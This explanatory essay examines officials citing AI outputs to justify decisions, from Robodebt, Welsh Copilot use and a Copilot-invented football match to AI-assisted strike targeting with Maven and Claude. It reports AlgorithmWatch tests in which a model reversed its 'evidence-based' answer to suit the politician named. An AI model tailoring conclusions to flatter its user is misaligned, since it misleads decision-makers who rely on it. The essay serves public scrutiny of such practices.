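# Citing AI outputs to justify government and military decisions

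## What does it mean to justify a decision by an AI output?

Governments and armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to search files, score people, rank targets and draft text. Officials and commanders sometimes cite what these systems return as a reason for their decisions, or as an excuse for decisions that went badly. An *AI output* is anything such a system returns that a person can cite, such as a chatbot's answer, a drafted letter, a risk score or a recommendation to strike.

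In an invented example, a minister has the legal power to close the Rivers Inspectorate, a small public body that checks private dams. One evening she asks a chatbot whether the inspectorate duplicates the environment agency's work. Her question is the *prompt*. The chatbot answers confidently that the two bodies overlap by about 70% and that a 2021 audit recommended merging them. There was no such audit. Researchers call a false statement or invented source that a language model presents as fact a *hallucination*. The next morning, the minister signs the closure order and tells parliament that "AI analysis" found the inspectorate redundant.

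Her statement leaves out the facts that would show whether the chatbot had anything to do with the closure. If she had no view before she asked, the four paragraphs are part of the *basis* of the decision, the information and reasoning that led to it. If she had promised a colleague the closure a month earlier, they are an *after-the-fact rationale*, a reason produced after the decision was made. If she tried several chatbots and kept the answer she liked, that comes close to *selective adherence*, which means following machine advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes or wants. If she believed what she read, one would suspect *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or its silence, without adequate checking.

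Her ministry also owns a *decision support system*, software that gathers information, ranks options or makes recommendations while a person formally decides. The ministry's system lists public bodies by cost, but she did not open it. *Human oversight* means the arrangements that let a person understand, question, overrule or stop an AI system. In this case, the only oversight was one tired reader with a phone. The *decision record*, the file that should show what she decided, on what information and why, contains the signed order but not the chat. If an unchecked dam later fails, an inquiry may find a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame because a machine came between the people and the result.

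### Evidence, authority and excuse

The minister can do three quite different things with the chatbot's answer, and speakers often slide from one to another within a single statement.

The statement "The analysis shows that the two bodies overlap" offers the output as evidence, so it should be tested like any other evidence. The test is where the figures come from, how often this kind of system is right about this kind of question, and whether somebody could reach the same result without it. A five-minute call to the audit office would have ruled out the 2021 audit as evidence. AI outputs can pass this test, and a well-tested forecast may be much better evidence than a minister's hunch. It also doesn't matter when she prompted the system, since finding a true figure late doesn't make it false.

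"The system recommended closure" is an appeal to authority: it asks the listener to accept the conclusion because of the source's standing, without examining the content. People constantly accept conclusions this way, often sensibly. A minister who is not an engineer accepts a dam engineer's certificate because the engineer has a licence and a field of competence, and an institution has decided that her signature counts. An AI system's authority likewise depends on whether someone entitled to do so gave it such standing for this type of decision, what trials came first, and whether the minister remained free to depart from its advice. A general-purpose chatbot has no such standing over the closing of inspectorates. A tool can also have authority without being accurate, as when an agency makes a poor tool binding on its own staff.

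Suppose a minister closes a dam inspectorate, citing an AI output that describes an invented audit. After harm occurs, she offers the excuse that the system got it wrong. That may be true, but it excuses her only if she was entitled to rely on the system. Whether she was depends on what she knew or could easily have learned about the system's errors, which checks she could have made, and how much was at stake. The output must also have influenced her decision. If she had already promised the closure, the invented audit didn't cause it and can't excuse it. If she offers the excuse honestly, she is also admitting that she closed the inspectorate on the basis of an unchecked answer.

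### What the machine does and what the person sees

All three tests depend partly on what the person could see of how the output was produced. In *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) distinguished traditional algorithms, which are rules that a human designs and programs, from machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from statistical inference over large amounts of data. Machine-learning models, including language models, tend to be less predictable and to inherit biases from their data.

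A language model is trained on a very large collection of text to predict which fragment of text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. When the minister sends her prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Some products also add web pages or files to the prompt. Otherwise, no step checks the answer against an archive. Text about merging public bodies very often cites an audit, so the model is likely to cite a plausible one, whether or not it exists. The software usually picks with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a different answer tomorrow. Along with the answer, the minister may see links or a display of "reasoning", but that reasoning is also generated text and may not match what produced the answer.

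To build a risk score, developers take past cases with known outcomes, choose features of those cases, and fit a weight to each. In logistic regression, a common method, the software adds the weighted features to a starting value to get a sum *z*, then converts it into a probability, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An invented score for benefit fraud might start at −3 and add 1.2 for a late form and 0.8 for a recent change of address. A claimant with both has *z* = −1 and *p* of about 0.27. If the agency has set its threshold at 0.25, the caseworker sees the words "high risk". Even if the model is well calibrated, about 73 of every 100 such claimants have not committed fraud. The caseworker may never learn this, or that a manager chose the threshold.

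Target-recommendation systems vary widely, and armed forces keep much about them secret, but they generally work in a chain of steps. Software takes in material such as drone and satellite images, intercepted communications, location data and older intelligence files. Trained models label objects in the images or score people by their resemblance to known fighters. Other steps link the results to a location and rank the candidates. An operator may see a marker on a map with a label and a confidence figure. That figure usually measures how well the data fit a learned pattern. It does not account for how old the intelligence files are or who else is in the building.

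### Why the real reason matters

A private person who closes a club doesn't have to explain why, but public bodies use power that the law gives them for particular purposes. The people affected by a decision can hardly contest it, or tell whether the official kept to those purposes, unless someone tells them the reason.

Courts have had to decide what happens when the official reason for a decision is respectable but false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. The Secretary of Commerce said that the Department of Justice (DOJ) had asked for the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the record, as recounted in Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), showed that he had moved to reinstate the question a week into his tenure, with no concern for voting rights, and that his staff had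 tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on that rationale. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court held that the stated rationale was reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived, a description that also fits the chatbot case. Chief Justice Roberts wrote, according to Courthouse News, that administrative law exists to make agencies offer "genuine justifications for important decisions".

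The Secretary's staff had to search the government for a department willing to make the request. A minister with a chatbot can get a tidy rationale in under a minute, and can reword the prompt until she does. Much as in the census case, an investigator would need to find out when she asked, exactly what she asked for, and whether the opposite answer would have changed anything.

The ruling is narrower than it may sound. Thomson Reuters noted in its summary that agencies may have both "stated and unstated" reasons, so a minister who disliked the inspectorate and also found real duplication would probably be safe. The Secretary lost because his explanation did not match his decision. Roberts also wrote that judges rarely review so extensive a record of informal agency action, and that it should be rare. Presumably, most contrived rationales are never reviewed by a judge who has the emails.

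In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada reviewed a registrar's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a Canadian-born man whose parents turned out to be Russian spies. The judges wrote that where the law requires reasons, those reasons must themselves justify the decision, and a justifiable outcome is not enough (quoted in Caselaw Ninja's *Reasonableness Review*). Double Aspect's *Vavilov and the "Culture of Justification"* (2020) explains that, as a result, an otherwise reasonable outcome cannot stand if the official reached it on an improper basis. On that approach, a court could overturn the closure even if the two bodies do overlap, because the minister's reason was an audit that never took place.

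But not every public act comes with reasons. *The Limits of a Culture of Justification*, on ruleoflaw.ca, gives the example of a municipal bylaw. A court reviewing one may turn to the record, but if there is none, it can do little except look at the outcome. If the minister closed the inspectorate by regulation, members of parliament might be the only people able to press her for the real reason.

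### Accountability, blame and liability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the legal scholar and political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify their conduct. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. Parliament, courts, auditors and ombudsmen are all forums for the minister, and professional bodies are forums for any of her staff who are members.

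Bovens meant the definition to exclude transparency alone. If the minister posted the whole chat online, she would help a forum do its work, but she would not yet have answered to one. The definition also excludes a press statement given without taking questions. Sanctions must be possible, though they need not follow, and they can be informal, such as a ruined reputation. A chatbot cannot be the actor under this definition. It will generate an explanation or an apology on request, but no committee can oblige it to appear, and it has no office to lose. When the minister tells a committee that the system got it wrong, she has begun to give her own account, which the committee may judge inadequate.

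Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, which usually depends on what she knew and controlled. It doesn't require a forum, so the colleague who extracted the promise may deserve a good share of the blame even if nobody ever questions him. Legal liability means that a legal rule imposes a penalty or a duty to pay. A ministry may owe compensation even if nobody did anything wrong, and an official may behave very badly without breaking any criminal law. Bovens also described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people handle a policy that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Software adds the people who built it, supplied its data and set its thresholds.

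### Robodebt

Australia had a case with nearly all of these features years before ChatGPT. Robodebt was a government scheme, begun in 2015, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The National Anti-Corruption Commission described the method in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The software took a recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, and compared each share with what the person had declared for that fortnight. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and invited them to disprove it. If they could not, it demanded repayment.

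For example, a casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, then lose the job and truthfully declare no income for the 13 fortnights on benefit. Averaging the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so the worker wrongly appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit.

Robodebt did not use machine learning. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun as saying that it "was not technically an AI system". Murray and colleagues thought the system's simplicity counted against those in charge, because it made the harms entirely predictable from the start. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that the problem was already evident in the pilot. It calculated that if the pilot's results held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably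 inaccurate (Self Employed Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, again questioned the legality of averaging in 2018, officials still defended it as using the best available evidence. The results also carried authority inside the agency. Compliance officers had previously examined files and questioned employers before raising a debt, but a whistleblower alleged that staff were now not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the person had already supplied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) pointed out that the letters did not explain the basis of the debt, so recipients could not assess whether it was wrong.

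The forum also failed at its first step. In 2017 officials misled the Ombudsman about earlier legal advice that income averaging might be unlawful, and that April he concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The scheme continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019. According to the Royal Commission, the government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

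In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading another department while it prepared the cabinet proposal and one by misleading the Ombudsman. It referred neither to prosecutors. The Commission could make its findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and key admissions were not admissible there. *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, published by Monash Lens, doubted that the two would suffer much beyond damage to their reputations. In Bovens's terms this is still accountability, though limited and late. The officials were held accountable for what they had concealed, and the averaging rule did not protect them.

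In November 2026 the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, warned that the government risked repeating Robodebt. *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), from the Vietnamese outlet Tin Tức, reports that one of the Centre's examples was a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. The tool often rates their needs too low, and the assessors who use it may not correct the result.

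## Who has defended decisions with AI outputs, and in what words?

The officials who ran Robodebt defended a formula that anyone could work through on paper, but more recent cases tend to involve a general-purpose chatbot, whose answers nobody can retrace that way. One of the fullest public records comes from Wales, where a minister closed a small public body after officials used Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in their review of it.

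### Industry Wales

The Welsh Government set up Industry Wales in 2013 as a wholly owned company. The company advised ministers on manufacturing and oversaw four smaller bodies, called forums, for industries such as car making and aerospace. On 2 October 2025 Rebecca Evans, the Welsh economy secretary, announced that the government would dissolve it. She had commissioned a review earlier that year, and in her statement she accepted its findings "in full" (Evans, 2025). She wrote that the economic and financial situation had changed dramatically since 2013, and she did not mention AI.

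The review discloses its use of AI. The Welsh Government (2026) released the text the following April, two weeks after someone requested it, according to the covering letter in its *ATISN 26822* (2026). Officials had interviewed 28 people, including the heads of Industry Wales and its forums, civil servants and a sample of businesses. They kept a full transcript of each interview and pooled the transcripts to keep the speakers anonymous. They then used Copilot to analyse the pooled transcripts and present the key findings under set themes. The review's next sentence begins "As such" and declares the key findings "a true and accurate reflection" of the interviewees' points. The team reported that it had carried out quality checks and corrected some grammar, but had made "no material changes" to the substance.

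The words "as such" make this an appeal to authority, because they present Copilot's analysis of the interviews as the reason to accept the findings as accurate. To offer the findings as evidence, the team could have had two officials sort a few transcripts by hand, without seeing Copilot's version, and then published how well the results matched. Its quality checks may have included a similar comparison, but the review does not describe them. It is also odd to count the lack of material changes in the findings' favour, because it shows only that the final text stayed close to Copilot's output, which may or may not have been close to the interviews.

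The review also gives few numbers. It says "a significant proportion" of interviewees would not rely on market intelligence from Industry Wales or the forums, which could mean eight or twenty of the 28 people interviewed. Officials may have chosen the phrase themselves, but a chatbot's summary would not have helped them be more exact. A language model that groups comments by theme doesn't keep a reliable tally of who said what, so someone has to check any count it gives.

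The Senedd's *Public Accounts and Public Administration Committee* (2026) discussed this at a hearing in the Welsh parliament on 4 March 2026. Keith Ridgway, the chair of Industry Wales, told members that he was "alarmed" to read that Copilot had evaluated the answers, and that relying on AI for this was "just wrong". Adam Price, a committee member, had been asking about the quality of the research, and the questioning turned to whether Copilot might give loud voices too much weight. Ridgway thought the officials should have brought the findings back to his board for validation. He said he didn't know whether Copilot had also produced the final report. His objection should be discounted somewhat, because his board belonged to the body under review. A chatbot may also be quite good at sorting 28 long transcripts into themes, and somebody could have checked the result, because the officials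 had full transcripts.

The committee's report later criticised the use of AI. The Morning Star's *Senedd report criticises use of AI in government decision* (2026) reports a government spokesman's reply that Copilot's role was "limited to" producing transcripts and to analysing and grouping comments into themes. He said officials had done the detailed analysis, assessed the options and prepared the review. This account is consistent with the methods section if Copilot's "key findings" were only the lists of themes in an annex, and officials wrote the conclusions in the body of the text. But the review had presented the use of Copilot as a reason to trust its findings, whereas the spokesman's defence was that Copilot had done rather little, although he still called its transcripts "full, accurate and unbiased".

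Without the interview transcripts, nobody outside the government can tell whether he was right about how little Copilot did, or whether its summary made closure more likely. The review presents its conclusions as drawn from the interviews, and many interviewees were critical. A significant proportion found the roles of Industry Wales and the forums unclear, and many of the businesses reported little or no proactive contact from them. There was also strong support among interviewees for a body to represent Welsh industry, which the review listed first in its concluding key findings. Some other complaints rested partly on documents that officials could check without Copilot. For instance, the forums' funding papers set vague targets, and the legal structure gave ministers limited control over bodies that they paid for. Ridgway himself thought that the evidence supported "some trimming rather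 than closure". The news aggregator Briefly carried the "alarmed" remark under the headline *Wales used Copilot to justify axing publicly funded body*, which leaves out a step. The officials used Copilot to vouch for a summary of interviews, and the minister cited the review as a whole.

Jenifer Baxter, the chief executive, raised a more serious doubt. She told the committee that the official running the review had called it "a review to close Industry Wales". When she queried this, she was told the official shouldn't have said so. If the official was describing a settled plan, the review only justified a decision already made, and a perfect summary of the interviews would not have changed that. Baxter was about to lose her job and had good reason to be angry, so her recollection does not settle the matter. But both witnesses also complained that the review gave value for money as a main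 reason without a costed comparison of the options. Baxter said the government could simply have announced the closure, and that the review only added confusion.

The auditor general had qualified the company's accounts over a failure to follow procurement rules, though the committee's chair said this was not connected with the closure. Nation.Cymru reported that the company had received about £10.6 million of public money since 2013. By the hearing, two of the four forums had announced they would close, and all staff except Baxter were due to leave by the end of March.

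### The match that never took place

The Welsh officials mentioned Copilot because they thought it reflected well on their work, while West Midlands Police did not mention it and then denied using AI.

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The police gave their assessment of the risk to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a forum of local agencies that advises on public safety and is coordinated by the city council. The group deemed the match high-risk, and the visiting supporters were barred. The police material referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that Copilot had made up.

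Craig Guildford, the chief constable, appeared before the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee in December 2025 and January 2026. According to Steerpike, *The Spectator*'s political diarist, he told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed the mistake on "one individual doing one Google search". On 14 January he sent the committee a "profound apology", writing that the false match "arose as a result of a use of Microsoft Copilot". He said he had honestly believed the Google explanation, which others had given him while he was preparing for the hearing. The police inspectorate reported the same day. A Home Office minister confirmed in a written answer, collected on Parallel Parliament's page *Craig Guildford* (2026), that the inspectors had referred to the force's use of AI in generating fictitious data.

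The output served as evidence in the assessment. It appeared as a factual claim about an earlier match, with no indication that it came from a chatbot. Looking for the match in a fixture list, probably one of the easiest checks in football, was enough to discredit the claim.

In his letter, Guildford then comes close to giving an excuse. If he honestly believed the Google story, that excuses his false statement to MPs, but not the false match. He explains the match only as the result of "a use of Microsoft Copilot", which does not mention any police officer typing a question, reading the answer or pasting it into a file.

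The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told the Commons that she had no confidence in Guildford but could not sack him, West Midlands News reported. He had left his post by the time the Home Affairs Committee published its *5th Report* (2026) on 22 February. According to LBC, the MPs found that the force had shown "confirmation bias" and had failed to do "even basic due diligence". On those findings, the force was not entitled to rely on the output. Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, reported for Sky News that the MPs also found more Copilot material than the force had first admitted to. The government responded to the committee in April. In late August, the police watchdog wrote to the committee about its investigation of officers, staff and the former chief constable (IOPC, *Letter from the Independent Office for Police Conduct*, 2026).

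Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* said that the false claim about a West Ham match was used "to help justify" the ban on supporters, which does not mean that it alone caused the ban. The force also relied on an inaccurate account of disorder around Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam, and Sky News had found discrepancies between that account and what the Dutch police said. Eichler (2026), in *MPs urge reform of local decision-making after fan ban review*, reported that political pressure may also have unduly influenced the advisory group. Given the Amsterdam account, the group might have offered the same advice without the West Ham match. The committee's phrase "confirmation bias" suggests selective adherence. On that reading, the force did not check the invented match because it suited what they already believed, and they might have looked much more closely at an output that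 made the visiting supporters seem harmless.

### Chatbots as a second opinion

Several heads of government and ministers have talked about using chatbots when they had no particular decision to defend. Ulf Kristersson, as Swedish prime minister, said that he consulted them for a second opinion. He drew sharp criticism, and Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role* reports a reply on his behalf that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that he used them "more as a ballpark". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied that AI could not give a meaningful opinion on political ideas and simply reflected its builders' views. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*.

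Kristersson's office was mostly answering a worry about leaks, while Dignum was asking why a prime minister should give weight to the answers at all. The word "ballpark" suggests that he gave them little. He cited no output in support of any decision, so his remarks don't count as evidence, authority or excuse in the terms used so far. But calling the answers a "second opinion" still gives them some authority. A second medical opinion is useful because another qualified doctor examines the patient independently, and a chatbot that has just read the prime minister's own description of the problem is not independent in that sense.

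German ministers have been more enthusiastic. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects several examples. Chancellor Friedrich Merz tried an AI tool on a planned pension law and found it "astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording". Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, told *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day with chatbots, Claude in particular. He gives the chatbot unsorted thoughts, asks it to order them and add two or three ideas, thinks about the result, and repeats the process four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. Perhaps the ministry considers this use private. AlgorithmWatch found it hard to see how a digital minister's structured thoughts could fall outside his job, and that seems right.

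Albania has gone further, at least in form, by presenting an "AI Minister" called Diella to handle public procurement. The title is a very direct way to give the system authority.

AlgorithmWatch also ran some small tests relevant to using AI for second opinions. Its researchers wrote prompts like those officials might write, asking a language model to summarise evidence or draft a position, and then changed one piece of context at a time. In one test, the prompt named a prominent politician as the audience and repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties. When the researchers replaced a politician from the centre-left SPD with one from the centre-right CDU, the model reversed its answer about which policy the "evidence most strongly supports". Some similar changes made no difference, and in some cases the model pointed out that the prompt was asking it to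 support a particular view. The researchers also had to invent their prompts, because officials' real ones are hard to obtain. Even so, a minister who mentions who she is and what her party has promised may get her own opinion back.

The same weakness appears when a legislator or commentator posts an answer from ChatGPT or xAI's Grok as proof that a strike was lawful or a policy was right. Readers don't see the prompt or any earlier answers the person discarded. Whether a strike was lawful also depends on facts that a public chatbot is unlikely to have, such as what the commanders knew about the target. If the post contains a good legal argument, that argument deserves an answer on its merits, but the chatbot's agreement doesn't strengthen it.

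Critics of AI can also end up citing it to support their arguments. Soon after telling the Senedd committee that it was wrong to rely on AI, Ridgway said that "you can put the review through AI and it'd be very critical". If he meant this as proof that the review was bad, he was appealing to the authority he had just rejected. More charitably, he meant that a chatbot can be made to criticise a document as easily as to endorse it, which is a fair argument against citing AI for either purpose.

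### The tariff formula and the Mosaic claim

Critics sometimes bring up AI outputs to discredit a decision that officials defend on other grounds. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on a long list of countries, including some very poor ones that rarely buy American goods. Observers worked backwards from the published rates to a formula that would produce them, then found that several chatbots offered this formula when asked how to "solve" trade deficits, with warnings that it was extremely simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch retold the story and said the administration seemed to have applied the chatbots' answers, but called the example "admittedly unprovable".

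The match between the rates and the chatbots' answers is evidence that an official used a chatbot, but it has at least two possible explanations. An official may have typed a question and copied the answer, or the official and the chatbots may have drawn on the same crude idea, which the chatbots had absorbed from economic writing in their training data. The simpler a formula is, the more likely the second explanation becomes, because more people will have thought of it already. The observers also wrote their prompts after the rates were public, when they knew which answer they were looking for. By then, any chatbot that could search the web might have found news coverage of the formula.

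Dated prompts or early drafts from the officials who did the calculation could settle whether the tariff formula came from a chatbot. Proof that it did would still do less damage than critics hope, because the formula's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it. If it sets a high tariff on a poor country for reasons that make no economic sense, that is a good objection whatever its origin. A chatbot origin would matter mainly if officials had claimed that expert analysis produced the rates when it had not, because their stated reason would then be false, much as the census rationale was.

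The claim about Iran has a similar gap, with far more at stake. It alleges that Mosaic, software from the American data-analysis company Palantir, shaped the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) findings that were cited before the attack on Iran in June 2025. This allegation combines several claims that would each need separate proof.

To link the software to the attack, someone would first have to show that the agency's analysts used it on the Iranian material that mattered. That would still prove little, since an agency may use a program for storing and searching files in every finding it makes without the program changing any of them. Next, they would have to point to a particular output, such as a flagged site or a suspicious link between two documents, and show that the finding would have been different without it. That is difficult where inspectors have also taken their own samples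 and measurements. Finally, they would have to show that the output affected the attack. A government that had already decided to strike might cite an agency's report only to justify that decision.

All this is still only a claim about what AI might have done. If someone proved it, the case would be stranger than the others, because the people who cited the findings might not have known that an AI output had contributed to them. They would have been relying on the authority of an international agency.

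### How the cases came to light

In both British cases, the AI output lost its AI label as it was passed up the chain. Copilot's themes had become "the Review's findings" when Evans accepted them, and a match that Copilot invented had become police information when the advisory group read it. The people at the top therefore defended documents without having traced where the contents came from. The politicians who spoke freely about their own chatbot use had no contested decision to defend. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but it would not be surprising if officials talked openly about AI in interviews and became much more guarded once a decision was under attack.

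The British cases came to light only through unusual circumstances. The West Ham error surfaced because the match did not exist. If Copilot had exaggerated the trouble at a real match, the claim would have been harder to disprove, and MPs might never have asked where it came from. In Wales, officials disclosed their use of Copilot in one paragraph of a document that the government first gave the committee in confidence. Without that paragraph, Ridgway would have had no cause for alarm. A list of known cases therefore makes offices that disclose their AI use look worse than those that don't. It also over-represents errors, because hardly anyone investigates the source of a claim that turns out to be true.

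Known cases are also a tiny share of governments' AI use. AlgorithmWatch notes that Redbox, a chatbot the UK government built for its civil servants, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025 and handled 30,000 messages a week. A successful request for the prompts of Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, produced seven fairly simple questions, including one about which podcasts he should appear on. Most Redbox messages were presumably routine, but nobody outside the government can tell how many answers fed into a decision, how many of those were wrong, or how often an official caught the mistake in time.

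Armed forces disclose much less than civil ministries, so the count is probably least reliable for the most serious decisions. Allegations inflate the count, because anyone can try a chatbot on a policy they dislike and announce a match. Listing the tariff formula as a confirmed case would treat its resemblance to chatbot output as proof that officials used a chatbot.

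## How do AI recommendations enter military strike decisions?

An AI output reaches a commander much as Copilot's invented match reached the advisory group in Birmingham. Someone accepts it and puts it in a report, and the next person sees only the report. A military strike involves more of these handovers, often with little time for each. The usual steps are collecting data, identifying what the data show, nominating a target, ranking it against others, choosing a weapon, reviewing the strike's legality, approving it and assessing the damage.

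### From sensor data to an approved strike

Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm in war, describes the early steps of a fictional strike in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*. "Kill chain" is the military term for the sequence from finding a target to hitting it. In the story, an army's software scans satellite images for changes and flags twelve unusual sites in a month. At one site, trucks keep visiting a disused community centre. The army tracks every phone that enters, and software intercepts and translates a text message sent from one of them. The analyst on shift doesn't speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable, so the analyst has to trust the translation. It contains the words "launching soon", which trigger an emergency procedure.

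Up to this point, software has done most of the work and nobody has signed anything. Software identifies the phone's owner as a 30-year-old man called Christo. A scoring system rates his likelihood of belonging to the opposing army at 7 out of 10, the threshold for classifying someone as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject the rating, and confirms it after looking at only some of Christo's posts, contacts and movements. Software writes the intelligence report, and the unit's commanders quickly sign off and send a drone. The drone's software then labels four people loading boxes as military-aged males, based on their size and gait. The analyst concludes that the cargo is probably connected with recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows.

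Airwars wrote the missing translator and the three minutes into its story to show what can go wrong. A better-run unit might avoid both, but each program in its chain would still work on the results of the one before. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which produced the project with Airwars, made this point in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*. If a nomination depends on five automated steps, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right in only about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). An analyst can catch some of the errors, but probably not many if all the evidence on the screen comes from the same five programs.

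A strike during a US raid illustrates the difference between detecting a vehicle and identifying the people in it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that American software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not settle whether the people in it were a threat.

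Once analysts have nominated a target, planners rank it against others and match a weapon to it. A larger bomb may kill more people next door, so the choice of weapon isn't purely technical. A military lawyer then advises whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and whether the planners have taken feasible precautions. The commander then decides whether to approve the strike. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but puts no explicit limits on where in the chain they can use AI. Software can therefore make a recommendation at any step before approval. After the strike, it can also help analysts judge the damage, and their assessment may affect later strikes if the software recommends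 weapons based on past results.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the US military, combines many of these steps on one platform. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained computer vision software to recognise objects in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after protests over its involvement, and Palantir took its place. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) distinguished the trained algorithms, which detect objects, from the Smart System, which combines their detections with drone, radar, satellite and text feeds. People call both "Maven", which causes much confusion.

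In a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how the system identifies a potential target and moves it into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. He said staff had previously done this across eight or nine separate systems, moving detections between them by hand. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Palantir's software also recommends weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance against similar targets.

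The United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this as ten times what was possible before. After a month the total had reached 13,000, O'Connor (2026) reported in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. These totals don't show how many of the targets were proposed by software, because a platform that gathers files and passes on approvals can "help" to strike a site that analysts found years earlier.

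According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Frank Whitworth, then head of the Pentagon's geospatial intelligence agency, said that a targeting team of 20 people using Maven had outperformed the 2,000-person cell behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per candidate. That is very little time to work out who is inside a house, though it may be plenty to dismiss a tractor.

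### What Claude reportedly does

The platform also includes Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. The Wall Street Journal first reported Claude's use against Iran, and the Washington Post followed with more detail. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two unnamed sources told the Post that Maven, with Claude added, had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the Post, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Unnamed sources also told CNN's Lyngaas that tools such as Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets.

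These reports agree that the combined system suggested targets, and the Post's sources add that it ranked them. It is much less clear which part did the ranking. Claude might have compared the targets itself, summarised the files while an ordinary scoring program put them in order, or turned a planner's typed question into a database search. Defense One (2026) said the usual account of Claude's role at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, is "not quite the right way" to understand it, because Claude is one part of a larger system. By contrast, NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* (2026) called Claude the "brain" on which Palantir built Maven. Maven can't have been built on Claude originally, since US forces were using its algorithms years before Claude existed.

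Many of the articles that repeat these claims rely on the same Post report and its handful of sources, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence.

Accounts of the software's legal role are even less detailed. According to The Decoder, The Guardian reported that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, likewise refers to reports that the Pentagon uses AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. Both accounts describe evaluation, and The Decoder attributes it to Palantir's system, of which Claude is only a part. They do not support the stronger claim that Claude drafts the legal justifications for strikes. "Automated reasoning" could mean that a language model writes legal arguments or that a program compares coordinates with a list of hospitals.

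### Why it matters who writes the legal justification

A legal check can stop a strike, for example by revealing that the building is a clinic. When planners instead ask a language model to justify a strike, it will usually find reasons. If they have in effect already chosen the target, its justification is close to an after-the-fact rationale, even if the model writes it before anyone fires.

When a lawyer writes an opinion herself, it is some evidence that she examined the target and stood by her conclusion, so a commander can reasonably cite it later. If software can draft the opinion in seconds, an investigator can't tell from the file whether the lawyer spent an hour on it or clicked "accept". The draft may also take its facts from the database that produced the target nomination. If that database lists a clinic as a barracks, the opinion will repeat the mistake, and a busy commander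 may take it for independent confirmation.

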